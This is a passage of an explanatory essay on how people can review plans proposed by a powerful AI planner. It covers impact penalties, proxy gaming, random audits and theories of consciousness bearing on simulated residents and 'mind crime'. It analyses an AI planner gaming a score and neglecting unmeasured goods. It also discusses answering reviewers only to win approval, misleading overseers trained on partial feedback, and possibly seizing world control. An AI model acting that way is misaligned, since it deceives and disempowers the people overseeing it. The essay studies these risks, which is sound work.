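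The formula itself has a weakness when the list of variables is long. Suppose there are 40 independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to go either way if the AI is off, and the AI forces 20 of them to "yes". No complete list of 40 answers then has a probability of more than about one in a million, so $R$ is also only about one in a million. Comparing one variable at a time would show a difference of 0.5 for each forced variable. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the measure might work too, and this comparison could be one. But it would miss changes in how the variables combine, just as approval rates by sex and by race didn't show that every Black woman was refused.

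Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an extremely powerful AI could gain control of the world and set the variables to whatever values it wanted. The penalty is therefore meant to stop the AI before it begins any sweeping changes. The penalty also relies on the AI's own estimate of $R$, since the AI calculates it with its own probabilities.

Someone still has to decide which variables to include. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, noticeably changing the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact meant the amount of mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Choosing variables by their physical size therefore doesn't work, and choosing them by their importance to people brings back part of the problem the proposal was meant to avoid.

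Naiff and Goel also show that a lot depends on which world the AI's effects are compared with. If they are compared with the world as it was when the AI started, the AI has a reason to prevent changes that other people want. If they are compared with the world in which the AI does nothing from now on, a self-driving car in the middle of a bend has to compare its steering with the crash that doing nothing would cause.

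A city that commissions a water plan wants a large impact, but only of a certain kind. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the AI's message from the impact penalty, so that the AI can influence the world through what it tells people but not in other ways. They warn that the message could still be very dangerous. A proposed plan is such a message, so the reviewer would have to judge it without help from the penalty.

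### What the planner is trying to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* suggests why a reviewer might not need to follow the details of a clever plan. Yudkowsky can't predict the chess champion Garry Kasparov's next move, but he can predict that a game against a weaker player will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he confidently expects to arrive without being able to predict any of the turns or needing to know where they started. A commenter on the essay contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. The odds of each bounce are enough to work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but predicting the result of the chess game requires knowing that Kasparov is trying to win.

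If the planner were competent and wanted everything the reviewer wants, the reviewer could rely on this argument and a very short summary. But the same reasoning applies to whatever aim the planner has. If it aims at the score in the five-goods model, we can predict with equal confidence that the score will be 20 and that the fifth good will get nothing. Similarly, a passenger who knows that his friend wants to reach the airport can't predict from that how much room the friend will give cyclists, unless the friend cares about them too. Chess also has fixed rules for what counts as a win, whereas the reviewer may have left out part of what would make the plan a success.

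A different hope is that gaming a measure requires unusual actions that people can notice. If people care mostly about things they can easily follow, as the comprehensibility principle holds, then a planner might have to exploit much finer details to raise a score without producing what the score stands for. For example, a player who finishes a video game in record time by exploiting a programming error moves in ways that no ordinary player does, and spectators can see that something is odd without understanding the error. This hope assumes that the planner has no aim better served by looking ordinary, or that something prevents it from acting on such an aim.

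Even then, the argument doesn't cover simple neglect, which a reviewer who watched only for strange actions would approve. The planner in the five-goods model only moves effort from one budget line to another, and a city that buys cheap, rusty pumps signs a normal purchase order.

Reviewers can also ask questions that the planner did not expect. Suppose that, once the plan is final, there is a probability $q$ that the reviewer asks about the fifth good and adds it to the score. A planner that maximises its expected score will give that good

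$$\frac{100\,q^2}{4+q^2}$$

units. This is 5.9 units if $q$ is 0.5, but only a quarter of a unit if $q$ is 0.1. The reviewer can make up for rare checks by giving them more weight. If the fifth good counts ten times over whenever the reviewer checks it, a probability of 0.1 is enough to bring back the even split. But if a plan has 10,000 unreported effects and the reviewer has time for ten questions, each answer would need a thousand times its normal weight, and the worst that a reviewer can usually do is reject the plan.

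The calculation assumes that the planner cares only about its expected score, can't tell which question is coming, and can't influence the answer. A planner that shared the reviewer's aims would have good reason to answer truthfully, and would probably have mentioned the fifth good already. One that only wanted approval would choose its answers, like its plan, for their effect on the reviewer. The reviewer can't tell the two apart from a record of popular plans, because training an AI on the approval of people who see only part of its results can teach it to make those people overestimate the results, as *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows. The reviewer therefore needs some answers from other sources. To find out whether water still reaches the top floors, for example, the city can send someone to turn on the taps in a few hundred flats.

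## Does welfare itself depend on physical detail, and would a full simulation reveal it?

We can't check whether a person feels anything as directly as we can check whether their flat has water, but in today's cities we don't need to. Suppose, though, that a plan for the distant future lets dying residents have their brains copied into computers, and its summary predicts a million digital residents who work, make friends and say they are happy. The summary could be accurate whether these residents are as happy as they say or feel nothing at all. Anyone who thinks welfare requires experience will value these two futures very differently, although everyone says and does the same things in both.

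Even if people value only large-scale outcomes, those include the happiness of a million residents. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what experience depends on, so it is unclear how much detail a summary must include to describe that happiness correctly.

### Experience and functional organisation

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what the parts of a system do, whatever they are made of. Chalmers (1995) defends a version of this view in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He defines a functional organisation by its components, the possible states of each, and the rules for how these states depend on earlier states and inputs and how they produce outputs. According to his principle of organisational invariance, two systems have exactly the same kind of experience if they have the same organisation at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states.

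A description is "fine enough" here if it determines how the system is disposed to behave. Describing a brain as just two hemispheres would leave out most of what determines behaviour. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough and that a coarser level might be. If so, a description of someone's experience can leave out nearly all the molecular detail but may still have to cover some 100 billion neurons.

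The principle concerns the laws of nature, so it allows that a copy without experience is logically possible. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can build a conscious machine. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have the right organisation.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

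Chalmers argues for the principle by imagining that surgeons replace his neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job. His functional organisation and behaviour stay the same throughout. If the final, all-silicon system felt nothing, his experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded gradually. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature works that way.

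If experience faded, there would be an intermediate system, Joe, with only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red uniforms but sees a pale pink. He reasons without fault, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience would not fade.

The philosopher John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might notice with horror that he was going blind while his voice went on describing the game. Chalmers replies that such a thought would have to correspond to something in the system's functioning, which hasn't changed. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, but unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning.

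In a second thought experiment, a silicon copy sees blue where Chalmers sees red. Somewhere in the series between them, there would be two systems that differed in no more than a tenth of their parts but had clearly different experiences. Surgeons could install both versions of that tenth in Chalmers's head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the colour he saw when looking at an apple, but he would never notice. Chalmers adds that the molecules in a brain change all the time while its organisation stays the same. If experience depended on such details, our own experiences might be changing without our noticing.

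These arguments show that denying the principle has implausible consequences, but Chalmers doesn't claim that they prove the principle. They assume that a rational person would notice a large change in experience. But if noticing is a functional process, it stays the same by stipulation, so someone who thinks that experience depends on the material a system is made of already expects the person's reports not to change.

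Others doubt that neurons are a fine enough level. According to *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024), complex integrated functions such as consciousness constrain fine-grained organisation more than functions that can be split into simpler parts do. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, require a simulation to match how a brain's internal parts respond when someone interferes with them. They argue that matching behaviour is not enough, because a gigantic lookup table could list the right response to every possible history of inputs and still lack the internal mechanisms on which experience may depend.

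Since no simulation will match a brain exactly, they also state what an approximate match would guarantee. Let $K$ be the organisation of a brain $B$ or a machine $M$, and $Q$ its experience. If experience is stable under small changes in organisation, there is a constant $L$ such that

$$d_Q\big(Q(B), Q(M)\big) \le L \, d_K\big(K(B), K(M)\big),$$

where each $d$ measures how different two things are. With an $L$ of 2, a difference of 0.01 in organisation could change experience by at most 0.02. If $L$ were a million, the same guarantee would be worthless. Nobody knows $L$ for a human brain, and Kanai and Ma leave open both how to measure these differences and which level of detail counts.

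### Integrated information

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) ties experience to physical causes instead of computation. Its central measure, $\varphi_s$, is roughly how strongly a system as a whole constrains its own past and future, beyond what its parts do separately. Theorists calculate it by cutting the system where a cut makes the least difference, so one weak link gives the whole system a low score. According to IIT, a system is conscious only if its $\varphi_s$ is higher than that of every overlapping system.

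*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* also applies this comparison across levels of detail, from brain regions down to quarks, and only the level with the highest $\varphi_s$ counts. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, give a minimal example with two units, each either on or off. Each unit has a 95 per cent chance of being on at the next step if both are on now, and otherwise a 5 or 6 per cent chance. The system has a $\varphi_s$ of only 0.005 when the units are treated separately, but 0.788 when they are treated as one larger unit.

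The larger unit does better because it is more predictable. Suppose it counts as on only when both small units are on. When on, it stays on with probability $0.95^2$, or about 90 per cent. When off, it switches on with probability 0.25 or 0.3 per cent, depending on which small units are on. The coarse description is therefore almost closed, meaning that the exact state of the small units hardly affects predictions about the larger unit.

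So IIT doesn't imply that every physical detail affects experience. As an illustration, Marshall and colleagues suppose that the brain's units are minicolumns (small groups of neurons) that update about every 30 milliseconds. A change in when a neuron fires could then affect the rest of the brain without changing experience, provided that no minicolumn changed its state.

Nobody knows the right level in advance. A full comparison requires the probability of every transition at the finest level, and Marshall and colleagues accept that nobody will have this for a real brain. Even 300 units contain about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible subsystems, not counting those built from larger units. The answer can also depend on the exact measure. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) reanalyses a two-unit system with an updated version of $\varphi_s$ and finds that whether the coarse level has the higher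 value depends on how deterministic the units are.

IIT and functionalism disagree most sharply about computers. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a simple system with a basic computer that simulates it perfectly. According to IIT, the two differ in experience because the computer's physical parts affect one another in a different pattern. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience.

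Chalmers considers a similar case and reaches the opposite conclusion. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person, then having these people take over one another's jobs, using written records, until one person does them all. He thinks the system would still have experiences if its causal organisation survived, even as marks on paper. A defender of IIT can reply that the physical organisation did not survive, but must then accept that experience fades or disappears at some stage while the system goes on describing it.

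Kanai and Ma object that starting from the computer's hardware is itself a choice made by an outside observer. The units that matter could be combinations of hardware elements that correspond more closely to the simulated brain. They also question IIT's assumption that a system can be conscious at only one level, though they don't claim to have shown it is false. Without that assumption, a simulation could have experiences at its own coarse level whatever its transistors were doing.

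### Which residents would count

Biological naturalists hold that consciousness requires a living body or brain, a position Seth examines in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. The table shows how the three views apply to the city's future residents.

| Resident | Functionalism | IIT | Biological naturalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living human | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
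| Human whose neurons are all silicon chips | Conscious | Depends on how the chips affect one another | Not conscious |
| Faithful brain simulation on an ordinary computer | Conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |

A reviewer who accepts one of these views could settle most cases without a description of every resident's brain, using one line on how many residents are simulations, what they run on and how faithfully they copy a brain. These facts are coarse, but a summary that counted only "residents" would leave them out.

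Uncertainty about the theory is harder to deal with because it affects all the digital residents at once. Suppose the reviewer gives functionalism a 60 per cent chance of being right and, if it is right, each of the million digital residents has one unit of welfare. The expected total is 600,000 units, but the real total is either a million or zero. Asking more residents how they feel would not reduce this uncertainty, since their answers would be the same whether or not functionalism is right.

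### What experiments on brains have tested

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison so far of IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, a rival that suits functionalists better. According to this rival theory, people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that engineers could apparently build such features into conventional computers. Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand which results would count against each theory, and neutral teams collected the data.

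The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. The prefrontal recordings also showed no sign of which face or object a participant was seeing. IIT predicted that visual areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but the synchronisation was brief. That result is less certain, because only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

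Ferrante and colleagues tested where and when the brain handles conscious content, because the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly. Supporters of either theory could therefore change their minds about the brain areas and keep the core, including what it implies about simulations. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the more important lesson is about the measurements rather than the theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out further tests in monkeys and mice, which may supply the single-neuron recordings that the human study lacked.

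Even much better brain recordings might not settle the question about digital residents, because a living brain has both the functional organisation and the physical causal structure, while the dispute is about machines that have only one of them. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), which defends IIT's distinction between function and experience, argues that the theory that best explains human consciousness should decide such cases. This is reasonable, but it requires extending a theory from brains to systems where nobody can check it.

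### Running the whole future

A full simulation of the plan would not show whether the digital residents feel anything, though a reviewer who distrusts every summary, or who thinks the city is computationally irreducible, might ask for one instead. The simulation would record the residents saying they are happy, just as Joe says the uniforms are bright red, and the reviewer would still need a theory of consciousness to interpret the record.

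The simulation would also have to start from the exact present state of the city, which nobody can measure. In a simple chaotic system where errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times as precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Extending it by thirty years would require measurements more than $10^{1600}$ times as precise.

A single run therefore shows one future that fits the measurements, but not how likely that future is. In the water-bill model, where the boycott has an 82 per cent chance of dying out early, most runs would show nothing alarming. The reviewer would need about 630 runs to estimate the other 18 per cent to within three percentage points. By the rule of three, looking for a one-in-a-thousand disaster would take about 3,000 runs. The starting details would also have to vary between runs to reflect what people don't know about the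 real city.

Nobody could then read all the results. A thirty-year simulation of a city of a million people covers 30 million years of individual life, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each year would need 250 working years. A person or program therefore has to choose which averages, warnings and sample days to report, and that report can leave out the same things as the original ten pages.

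A stored simulation has a big advantage over a ten-page summary because the reviewer can go back to it with new questions. A reviewer who starts to worry about the public baths, for example, can look up who used to meet there, but they have to think of that question first.

### People inside the simulation

A simulation accurate enough to show how residents would suffer may itself contain someone who suffers. Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains this by comparison with modelling an aeroplane. A rough model might include only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but engineers need one that tracks the airflow over the wings. As the predictions improve, the calculation becomes more like a detailed simulation of a flight. The best predictive model of a person may similarly come to resemble a mind.

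Nick Bostrom called this danger "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the book, describes it as an AI containing morally relevant computations and treating them badly. For example, an AI might simulate humans to learn about their psychology, then quickly destroy them. It need not be cruel to do this, since it may only be trying to make a good forecast.

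The 3,000 runs a reviewer needs to look for a rare disaster would contain 3 billion simulated residents. If functionalism is right and the simulation is detailed enough, these residents are people, and those in the disaster runs experience the disaster. If IIT is right, an ordinary computer could run all the simulations without any resident feeling anything.

One commenter on the guide would count it as a qualified success if an AI did this only until it matured and then stopped, because the later benefits would far outweigh the harm. That argument might justify the harm but doesn't reduce it, and a city that only wants a better forecast of its water supply could hardly use the same argument.

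### A test that must never pass a person

Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), considers how an AI could avoid creating such people. An AI looking for the best explanation of human behaviour might build and discard trillions of models. Some of these models could be people, though not necessarily the same people the AI is modelling, and they would die when the AI discarded them.

Yudkowsky doubts that leaving details out of a model of a mind would reliably prevent the model from being conscious. The model could represent part of the mind only as an abstract quantity with a range of possible values, but that quantity would still affect the rest of the calculation. The calculation as a whole might still be conscious, and he asks how anyone would know that it wasn't.

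He proposes a test that settles only the easy half of the question. A nonperson predicate $N$ gives each computation $x$ a value of 0 or 1, with the requirement that

$$\text{if } N(x) = 0, \text{ then } x \text{ is not a person.}$$

A value of 1 means only that $x$ might be a person, so the test may reject any number of harmless simulations. But it must never clear one that contains a person. A test that always returns 1 meets this requirement but is useless, because it would forbid even a pocket calculator. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no test better than trivial ones like this.

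Several tests can be used together, with a computation counted as safe to run if any one of them returns 0. An AI can then clear simple models quickly and save the harder tests for models of people. But every test has to be sound, because one faulty test can clear a model that is a person even if all the others would have blocked it. Even a tiny error rate matters at Yudkowsky's scale. If a trillion of the models were people and a test wrongly cleared one in a billion of them, it would clear a thousand people.

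A commenter asked why people had to solve this before building the AI, when the AI might solve it better. The reply was that the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. Another commenter doubted that personhood is all or nothing, since we care somewhat about dogs and a little about flies. A perfect nonperson predicate could classify a simulated dog in pain as a nonperson, so a reviewer who cares about suffering would need a stricter test.

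Such a test is itself a coarse-grained description of a very detailed process, because it sorts every possible computation into two classes, "might be a person" and "not a person". It is less demanding than most summaries because only the "not a person" class has to be uniform. That class must contain no people, while pocket calculators can be grouped with people in the other. Drawing the line still requires a theory of consciousness. Someone who trusted IIT could classify everything that runs on an ordinary computer as "not a person", but if functionalism is right, that rule would misclassify every simulated person.

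Simple models avoid most of this risk. A city could forecast how many households will lose their water by representing each household with ten numbers, such as its size, its income and the age of its pipes. Hardly anyone would think that those numbers could suffer. The risk becomes serious when a reviewer wants to know how a particular family would cope with losing its home, and can find out accurately only by simulating the family members' minds.
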